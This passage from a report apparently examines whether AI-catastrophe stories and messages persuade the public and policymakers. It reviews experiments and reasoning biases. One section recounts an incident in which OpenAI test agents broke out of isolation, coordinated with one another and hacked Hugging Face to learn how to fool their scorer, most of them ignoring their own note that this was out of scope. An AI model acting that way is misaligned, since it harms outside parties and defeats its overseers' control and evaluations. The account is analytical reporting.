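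Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's and 0.54 for the child's. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. The estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals make a gain of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Those who had read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to do so, but this difference could be due to chance. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

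These results exclude nearly a third of the 2,422 people who passed the quality checks, because they did not read both futures. The researchers had planned this exclusion from the start. It left 659 people in the report group, 515 in the stranger's letter group and 480 in the child's letter group. If the groups started at similar sizes, more people gave up on the letters than on the report. Those who stayed were probably more sympathetic readers, which should have favored the letters, so the lack of an effect on support is even more striking.

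The letters affected only some feelings. Parents who read them were no more fearful, hopeful or motivated to act than those who read the report, and motivation was the emotion most closely linked to support for the policies. The letters also didn't make climate change feel less uncertain or the future more vivid, so we can learn little from them about the effect of a letter that did make the problem feel closer.

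The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so other teams would need to repeat it. But a failure story could have the same effect. If everyone who tries to stop the AI fails, as in *A Friendly Face*, a reader may decide that regulating AI is pointless.

### Whom a story moves

A story can fairly easily produce closeness or empathy because the reader only has to imagine an event. To support a measure, the reader also has to believe that the event could happen, that the measure would help, and that it is worth its cost. Many people made up their minds about these things long before they read the story. In the As-If Machine trials, the same difference in closeness was associated with a larger difference in attitudes on satellites, where few people had an opinion, than on science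 funding.

People new to a subject responded most. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the As-If Machine raised closeness by 0.55 SD and policy attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with the fixed story. Among the better informed, closeness rose by 0.16 SD and attitudes did not change. In the satellite trial, attitudes rose by 0.68 SD among the less informed and 0.47 SD among the rest, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

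*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar result for AI, from a survey at a public event at Harvard. After a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People already familiar with the subject changed their estimates less, though some of them may have started with estimates so high that they had little room to raise them. The event was not a story, and its audience had chosen to attend.

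The trials measured people's answers immediately after a single story, so they can't show how long a newcomer's change of mind lasts. An official who deals with AI every week resembles the better-informed participants and will probably keep their existing view of a bill. A story is more likely to sway a newly elected legislator, and may be most likely to sway someone who has never thought about AI policy. Such people are probably harder to find than people who have never thought about satellite security, because AI is in the news far more often.

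## What one detailed plot does to judgements of likelihood and blame

A believable plot can make readers think a catastrophe is more likely than the author does, and it can fix their view of who caused it. These effects come from detail and a main character, which an author can't simply leave out because a story needs them.

### Seven steps in a row

Under the conjunction rule, a basic law of probability, two events together can't be more likely than either of them alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which the first happens. The probability of a whole chain of events is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on.

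*Agentic Mess*, the camp team's story about a program that copies itself, has about seven such steps. If each were 80% likely once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a probability of about 21% (0.8 to the seventh power). The 80% is invented, and some steps are probably less likely than that. Even at 90% each, the story would be slightly less likely than not. An official who finds every step plausible may still think that the ending is probable.

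Critics can misuse the rule too, making the plot look less likely than it is by multiplying the everyday probabilities of its steps. They should use the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, which may be much higher. For example, governments might cope well with most emergencies but still fail to coordinate when payments and telephones have stopped working.

### Why added detail persuades

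*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Although many of these forecasters had used scenarios in their work, the average estimate for both events (0.47%) was more than three times the average for the suspension alone (0.14%).

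Students also judged a more detailed disaster to be more likely. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another put the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from how likely the cause is to produce the effect. An invasion of Poland could easily have ended diplomatic relations, and that high likelihood raises people's estimate of both events happening.

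Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by likelihood. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" below a version in which he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, although the shorter version also covers other motives, such as revenge and self-defence. A motive raised the estimate when it was plausible but would not have occurred to the reader. Failure stories often include such motives. Few newcomers would guess that a program might copy itself so that several copies can share the work, but it makes sense once they hear it. The details that teach newcomers the most may therefore also inflate their estimates of likelihood the most.

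The forecasters' judgements are partly defensible, because each forecaster saw only one version, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. They could then reasonably think a break more likely, and much of the purpose of a failure story is to show people such routes. But people also break the rule when they see both statements. Of 115 students, 58% said that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. When the age and the heart attack referred to different men, the share fell to 29%, so the error depended largely on the link between age and heart attacks.

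When students estimated percentages for the same two groups of men, 65% gave the higher figure to the combined group. Asking instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group reduced this to 25%, and first asking how many were over 55 reduced it to 11%. An author could use this method by asking readers to imagine 100 futures in which companies build such an agent, then to say in how many it escapes and in how many of those nobody stops it. The method may work less well on readers who have just spent half an hour absorbed in the plot.

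Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but considered them highly misleading as the main tool for judging probability. Yudkowsky later used the Polish example against futurists, and in *Conjunction Fallacy* he invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

### Many routes to one outcome

A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a plot's steps and gets 2% has shown that this particular plot is unlikely, but the catastrophe could still happen in other ways. If there are ten routes to it, each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one happening is 20% when no two can happen together and about 18% when they are independent.

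The routes have to be distinct, though. If an author takes a story with a 2% probability and writes one version set in California and another set in Shanghai, the two versions split the original 2% between them rather than adding another 2%. There are also many routes to a safe future. Developers might solve the problem, a regulator might stop the one dangerous project, or the technology might stall. Counting the ways things could go wrong is no use without an estimate of how likely each one is.

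According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios give a higher probability to an outcome that needs one series of likely steps than to an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A company's plan for keeping an AI under control is one example. A single failure story can therefore make the route it describes seem too likely and draw the reader's attention away from the others. A sceptic who finds a hole in that one plot may also feel entitled to dismiss the danger.

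### Several stories or a stated range

An author can address this by writing several stories that differ in important ways, or by stating how likely the plot is and how likely the outcome is by any route. For example, the author could write one line at the top of the page, with illustrative figures here: "We give this sequence about 2%, and loss of control by any route between 10% and 30%." Readers could dispute those estimates, whereas "not meant to be a prediction" gives them nothing to dispute. Christiano came close to this when he said how far his second story departed from what he expected.

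*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five core scenarios instead of one detailed plot. It is written mainly for policymakers. Two questions separate the scenarios: whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The two questions alone would give four combinations, but the team also used other factors, consulted experts and looked for combinations that fit together. Each scenario has a section on its assumptions and splits into two paths, making ten endings in all. A minister who reads the whole set will see several possible futures for AI, not just one in which a program escapes.

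*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, takes a similar approach, combining six uncertainties into five narratives. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to rapid progress with large economic effects. The scenarios deliberately leave out new policies so that officials can add one and ask what it would change in each. In *A Friendly Face*, by contrast, lobbying and lawsuits have already delayed the government's attempt at oversight, and the story gives readers no point at which to try a better law.

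A set of scenarios still doesn't show how likely each one is. Readers may assume that ten endings are equally likely, or that the true future must be among them. A whole set also takes much longer to read than one story, and a busy official may read only the most exciting scenario. For a short film, one plot with a stated range is probably more realistic.

### Which plots get written

The good-story bias that Bostrom described can make even an honest collection lopsided, because writers choose plots that work as stories. *Existential Risks* considers the whole range of ways humanity could die out, many of which would make poor films. The LessWrong wiki's *Good-Story Bias* gives the example of a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning. Nobody struggles against it or learns anything, so audiences rarely see it and may think it far-fetched as a result.

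Unlike the conjunction error, which occurs when someone reads a single story, good-story bias affects which stories exist. It doesn't always make the future look worse, because sudden extinction is as hard to sell as a future in which a dull technical standard prevents the disaster. A good plot needs a danger that grows slowly enough for somebody to notice it and fail to stop it. Both camp stories have such a danger, and an official who knows only stories like these might expect months of warning.

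Yudkowsky warns against generalising from fictional evidence. A summary of his essay in *SEQ RERUN The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing* describes fiction as a data set that writers have invented and selected for their own purposes, so it doesn't represent the world. Someone who has read twenty stories in which an AI escapes has learned what the writers chose to write, but hasn't observed any escapes.

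*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* also raises the defence that a science fiction author has already thought hard about the future, so others might as well use that thinking. This is partly right, because a reader can take an argument from a story and check it, for example by asking a programmer whether a model could detect that it was being tested. But the reader can't use the ending in the same way, because the author decided it.

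### The likeliest storyline and the median outcome

A detailed plot can also mislead readers when it is meant as a forecast, as critics said of AI 2027. AI 2027 set out the storyline its authors considered most likely, but many readers took the year in the title to be the date by which the authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to have arrived. The authors' median dates, which they thought were as likely to be too early as too late, were later. They have since revised their dates.

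The two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In another seven-step example, each step has an 80% chance of happening on schedule and otherwise comes a year late. The storyline with no delays has a 21% chance of happening. Any particular storyline with one delay, say at the third step, has only a 5% chance, so the on-time storyline is by far the most likely. Yet there is a 79% chance of at least one delay, and the median outcome is a year late. The chance of being two or more years late is 42%.

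An author who picks the most likely event at each step will tend to write a story in which things happen earlier than the median forecast, because delays can add up and there is much less room for events to come early. This is reasonable if the author gives the median date alongside the story. A legislator needs that date, or ideally the whole range, to decide how soon a law has to be in force. Without it, the story may cause unnecessary haste, and then ridicule when the predicted events don't happen on time.

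### A plot needs somebody to blame

Stories also simplify causes. In a plot, somebody wants something and acts to get it, and in a story about AI the obvious choice for that role is the AI. A missing alarm or a badly drafted contract can matter just as much, but neither works well as a character. In July 2026, a real event let people argue about this with evidence.

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation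 that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Redwood Research on the investigation.

The real agents resembled the fictional one in *Agentic Mess*, which also causes its trouble in pursuit of a better test score. Many of the real agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They mostly attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had answers that would have passed, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

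The differences between the story and the real incident also matter. The fictional agent comes from hobbyists, while the real ones belonged to one of the world's leading AI companies. In the story, copies fight over computing power, but the real agents largely cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. The real break-in did not lead to blackouts or empty shops. The camp team correctly imagined that an agent would pursue a better score, but guessed wrong about much of what followed.

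Journalists quickly presented the hacking incident as a story. NPR's headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared a printout of Hugging Face's 23-page account to a "sci-fi novel".

### The case against the company

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this is the wrong story. In an interview summarised in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident completely. She calls the talk of rogue machines a "convenient framing" because it credits the models with an intent they don't have, which excuses the company and advertises its products as unstoppable.

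The dates support much of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity disabled part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board.

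Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were responsible. One security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) called the failure to watch a known target "nothing short of negligence".

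OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the company's plan into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Only alignment concerns what the models try to do. The other three parts concern what the company failed to block, notice or stop.

### The case that the agents' behaviour matters

METR's investigators read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and the models don't seem to have innocently misunderstood the task. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside what they had been asked to do. One noted this and continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". These concerns seldom changed what an agent did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent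 considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

This is evidence that ordinary practice would have dealt with only part of the problem. The agents also used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, so Khlaaf's claim that ordinary practice would have prevented everything is probably too strong. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took nearly the opposite view in Fortune, calling such a hack just a matter of time (Toner, 2026).

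The investigation has limits, however. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says that every omission important to its conclusions is noted. The investigators had six days on site and too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions they had agreed not to examine. The investigators therefore can't clear the company of negligence, and don't claim to have done so.

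Khlaaf mostly explains why the agents were able to break out, while METR mostly describes why they tried. OpenAI has to answer for both the confinement and the agents' behaviour, because it trained the agents as well as confining them. It says that a training run rewarded some of the behaviour that later appeared in the attack. Calling the incident an alignment failure doesn't move responsibility from the company to the machine, even if the phrase "rogue AI" suggests that it does.

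The phrase can still affect what an official does next. *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, an article in the magazine In Business Phoenix, argues that it turns decisions about access and monitoring into "a story about machine personality". Laws can require inspections or make a company pay for damage, but they can't punish a program. Experiments are needed to show how far human-like wording shifts people's judgement, but people are clearly tempted to see AI agents as characters. Under the LessWrong copy of METR's report, for example, a reader asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join in, so that people could honour and remember it.

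Conversely, if the whole plot is about careless staff, a legislator may conclude that careful staff are enough and never ask why the agents tried to cheat. A writer who wants to convey both the agents' behaviour and the staff's decisions could use 27 June, when the people on call had an alert and an evaluation to finish, and let the evaluation run. The agents would still act as they do in METR's account, but the reader would also see when a rule about stopping tests might have made a difference.

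## Experiments with AI risk messages on the public and on experts

Critics of the phrase "rogue AI" fear that describing software as if it were a person changes whom people blame when it does harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested human-like wording on 718 Americans with no background in computer science and found very little effect. Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophe, and some of their views changed.

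### Wording and content

The 718 participants read seven or eight pages explaining either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited each set of texts into two versions and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. Participants read either that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

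Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for harms such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. They also answered questions about loss of control, AI's effect on work, safety testing, and AI's overall impact on society. With both subjects combined, human-like wording had no clear effect on any of the 13 outcomes, and for 12 of them the data favoured no effect. However, the explainers described no accident or attack, so readers had no event to blame anyone for. A headline about agents that hacked a company, or years of such headlines, may have a different effect.

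The 97 people read a packet the researchers call "Doomsday". It combined excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail experiments. The packet contained arguments and reports rather than a failure story. The table gives the average change in each group's answers on five-point scales, with the two versions of each explainer combined.

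| Question | Doomsday packet | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

Hou and colleagues report very strong evidence that the Doomsday readers changed their minds about society and safety testing. However, both changes were smaller than the half point that the researchers considered small but meaningful on these scales. They tested only the change within the Doomsday group. Compared with the readers of the explainers, who became slightly more positive, the Doomsday readers moved by about half a point on both questions.

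Comparing the groups makes more difference for loss of control. Agreement fell slightly among Doomsday readers, and the researchers call this result inconclusive. But they asked different, more extreme questions after the reading. People who agree that advanced AI may become harder to override don't necessarily agree that nobody will be able to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may have increased concern about loss of control by about 0.2 points compared with the explainers on language models and nearly 0.6 compared with those on recommendation systems. These are rough calculations from the published averages, and chance may explain part of the difference.

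Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a chatbot conversation in their own words. They report strong evidence that Doomsday readers used more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor they give, 2.671, is in the range they otherwise treat as inconclusive.

### Arguments, counterarguments and a story

A short argument changes people's views much less than a packet of warnings might suggest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. AI Impacts ran the polls itself and calls them "small and scrappy". Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, and then gave a second estimate.

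In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, the result reversed, with 21 people lowering their estimates, 7 raising them and 12 keeping them the same. This reversal is based on only 40 people, not 500, but chance is an unlikely explanation, since 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about once in 80 attempts. However, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments between polls instead of randomly assigning who saw them, so another difference between the polls may have contributed.

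This is a bad sign for anyone who wants to persuade legislators with an argument or a story, because AI companies and their lobbyists will supply the counterarguments. One commenter suggested answering each counterargument, which might cancel its effect. AI Impacts had not tried this.

One of the eleven texts was a control. Like the others, it was framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising participants' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. Either many of them weren't reading closely, or they used "compelling" to mean something other than "a good reason to worry". Participants also changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Some of the changes in both directions are therefore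 noise.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst. This is surprising because campaigners use the argument constantly, but the text gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. A commenter thought this figure might have lowered the estimates of people who had started with a higher one. The most successful arguments concerned ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example because of dangerous tools or the speed of change. They did better than arguments about AI systems with their own aims, the usual subject of failure stories.

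None of these texts was a story. The closest thing to a direct comparison between a failure story and other texts is Wilson's pilot study with 100 Americans. Each person read one of four texts, which took about three minutes:

- a summary of what experts fear;
- an explanation of literal goals and instrumental aims;
- an analogy about superintelligence;
- a hypothetical story about gradual loss of control.

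79% of readers said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation. The story had the highest average scores (1.88 for concern and 2.04 for regulation), and the explanation of goals had the lowest (1.24 and 1.60). Chance could easily explain the differences between the four texts (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). If the true differences in concern are as large as those Wilson observed, a study would need about 210 readers to have a good chance of detecting them.

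Wilson had no comparison group and did not measure opinions before the reading. Participants reported how much their opinions had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the answer the questioner hopes for. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family. Their answers seem to be part of the averages, because an average of 1.88 is possible with 25 whole-number scores but not with 20.

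Wilson nevertheless calls it a definitive finding that brief reading can shift concern, citing a medium effect size. That figure (Cohen's f) measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern. It would be zero if all four had raised concern equally, so it can't show how much concern rose. Wilson did the study as a project for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and hopes to help build a mass movement to slow AI development.

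### Newcomers and experts

The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an hour-long talk and discussion rather than a few minutes' reading. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

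Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. Soares had an interest in the result as the book's author, the speaker and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the same risk. The study had no control group, such as people who attended a different talk or answered the questions twice without hearing a talk. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the two surveys for 89 of them.

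The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, so a few people changing range can move the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

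Newcomers accounted for much of the increase. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but the difference between newcomers and the rest is clearer. People familiar with the subject had not started with significantly higher estimates, so having less room to raise them probably explains little of the difference. However, participants described their earlier familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion may have changed their idea of what an expert knows.

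The audience was unusual. Even before the talk, its median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a large 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask people to assume that companies would face little outside interference. Attendees may also have felt pressure to report more concern after listening to the book's author, even in an anonymous poll.

Estimates rose despite Kestin's objections, while the written counterarguments in AI Impacts' poll apparently lowered them. This may be because Soares could answer each objection immediately, as the commenter on the polls had recommended, but the two audiences were so different that this is only a guess. If it is right, a campaigner who shows a film to officials should invite a sceptic and allow time for replies.

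Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested written material on people who work with AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 87 got past the reading. Each had received one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, summarising the fear that AI will pursue the wrong aims;
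- an excerpt from Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*;
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid AI progress, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline.

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between texts were significant. The vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one participant objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others complained about extending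 trends from a graph.

Field suggests that experts hold coherent views of AI that are hard to shift, with some seeing it as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. This may be right, but the experiment is too small to support it. With about 22 people per text, a comparison between two texts had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about 0.85 SD or more. Stories in other fields usually have much smaller effects, so Field could easily have missed a real effect.

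The results cast doubt on the idea that experts are unmoved because they already know the arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, or had heard only the name. Those less familiar with the idea tended to think that others exaggerate the risk, though the correlation was weak (0.23). Field infers that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but the reverse is also possible, because people who don't take the risk seriously have little reason to read about it.

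Field ran the survey through the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, which funded it. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample had been on the same fellowship. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI safety or unusually keen to dispute it.

### Extinction or everyday harm

If extinction seems too remote to persuade people, campaigners could talk about harms that AI already causes. Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present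 harms, which worried people much more than catastrophe did.

Campaigners who warn of extinction don't seem to draw attention away from the other subject, at least not with a few headlines. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction isn't the best subject for winning support. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press for AI regulation. They recommend avoiding the subject because extinction feels distant from people's own lives, reminders of death make people defensive, and most people underestimate exponential growth.

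An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times on average. This format makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message as important.

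Messages about jobs did best overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. One of the worst messages was a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, people chose that theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

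The test ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed a participant's view or led anyone to sign a petition. A message could come last and still persuade many people. A sentence about extinction also isn't a test of a failure story, which has room to explain how the catastrophe happens. The therapist message does suggest that being a first-person anecdote isn't enough to make a message persuasive.

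Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. By these figures, wider concern about jobs does not explain why jobs won. People may find it easier to imagine what a politician could do about jobs, or may think the effects on jobs will reach them sooner. In focus groups, however, people rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

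Death-related messages may also fail in ordinary life even if they work in experiments. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 to finish the task and required them to pass a reading test, whereas someone who sees a headline about extinction on a phone can scroll past it. That difference would explain how a Doomsday packet can change opinions even though Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people search the web for "AI extinction".

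### A real incident as evidence

Campaigners have options besides warning of a distant extinction or a present-day harm to children or jobs. For example, the research firm Engagious tried using the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

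In July, the script for AI safety rules supported its warnings about catastrophe with statements by the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these statements with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had seemed like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

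The firm does not say how many people took part, who paid for the tests, or how large the effect was. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance replacing an argument that AI is making people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The August script acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several other films, but the script may have prompted this. No group heard the new script without the Hugging Face incident, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from it.

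Still, the result fits what AI Impacts found about expert opinion. Famous names don't seem to persuade people much on their own, especially people who distrust them. A film-maker who wants to persuade such an audience might do better to begin with the Hugging Face attack. Engagious did not test a fictional story, so the reported effect can't be credited to the story form. Participants may have responded because the attack really happened.

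People in the July groups supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The August script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules or that companies would obey them. If support doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe, a campaigner with little time may gain more by describing a policy than by telling a story about catastrophe.

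### Understanding and lasting change

Most of these researchers asked people how worried they were or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The table shows what each study measured. Probability estimates count here as a rough measure of concern, although someone can think an event is likely without worrying much about it.

| Study | What people read or heard | Concern | Understanding | Policy support | Policy attention |
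|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Explainers or warnings | Yes | Reading test, used to exclude people | No | No |
| AI Impacts | Arguments | Probability estimate | People said whether they understood | No | No |
| Wilson | Arguments or a story | Change reported by readers | No | Change reported by readers | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Talk and discussion | Probability estimate | No | Only whether AI risk should be a global priority | No |
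| Field | Arguments, a scenario or news | Yes | Familiarity with terms, before the reading | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages | No | No | Which message would prompt action | No |
| Engagious | Script with a real incident | Yes | No | Six measures | No |

None of the seven studies tested whether a text had improved anyone's understanding of how people could lose control of an AI system. Hou and colleagues came closest, with a reading test that included a question for readers of the Doomsday article on what "goal drift" means. But people took the test immediately after each article and chose from four answers, and the researchers used the scores only to exclude careless readers.

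Confidence is a poor measure of understanding. At Harvard, the newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. The researchers interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could produce the same feeling in someone who would struggle to explain the argument the next day.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring understanding, although it covers everyday failures instead of catastrophes. The researchers surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, using 24 short scenarios, many of them based on reported incidents. Each scenario describes an ordinary use and a failure. In one, the owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks Waso for advice, and it replies that the dog is at the end of its life and lists clinics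 that will put it down. Eight experts in responsible AI judged what type of failure each scenario illustrated, and the researchers reclassified two scenarios as a result.

Participants generally knew about failures that users can see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect and use data. This is a problem for failure stories, because deceptive alignment also begins in training and leaves nothing odd in the answers. A reader who expects AI to fail by giving silly answers may not see why an AI that answers very well could be dangerous.

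Li and colleagues designed their survey to find out what people notice, not to teach them, but its separation of use from failure could also make a good test of a story. Researchers could give people the opening of *A Friendly Face*, stop before anything goes wrong, and ask what might happen and why. People who had first read a different story about deceptive alignment should give better answers than people who had read an unrelated text. If they were more frightened but their answers were no better, the story would have raised concern without improving their understanding.

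None of the seven studies in the table reports a follow-up survey weeks or months later. All their before-and-after comparisons come from a single session or evening, when people still remember the text and may want to seem consistent or cooperative. A follow-up needn't be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 readers online, and surveying them again a month later would probably have cost no more, although some wouldn't have replied.

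## What legislators and their staff do with stories

The people in those experiments only had to say what they thought, but a legislator also has to decide whether to spend time on the subject, and may have to defend that decision to colleagues, journalists and voters. Researchers have tested stories on policymakers far less often than on the public, and mostly with texts on health or childcare, though one large trial was about AI.

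### A busy and wary reader

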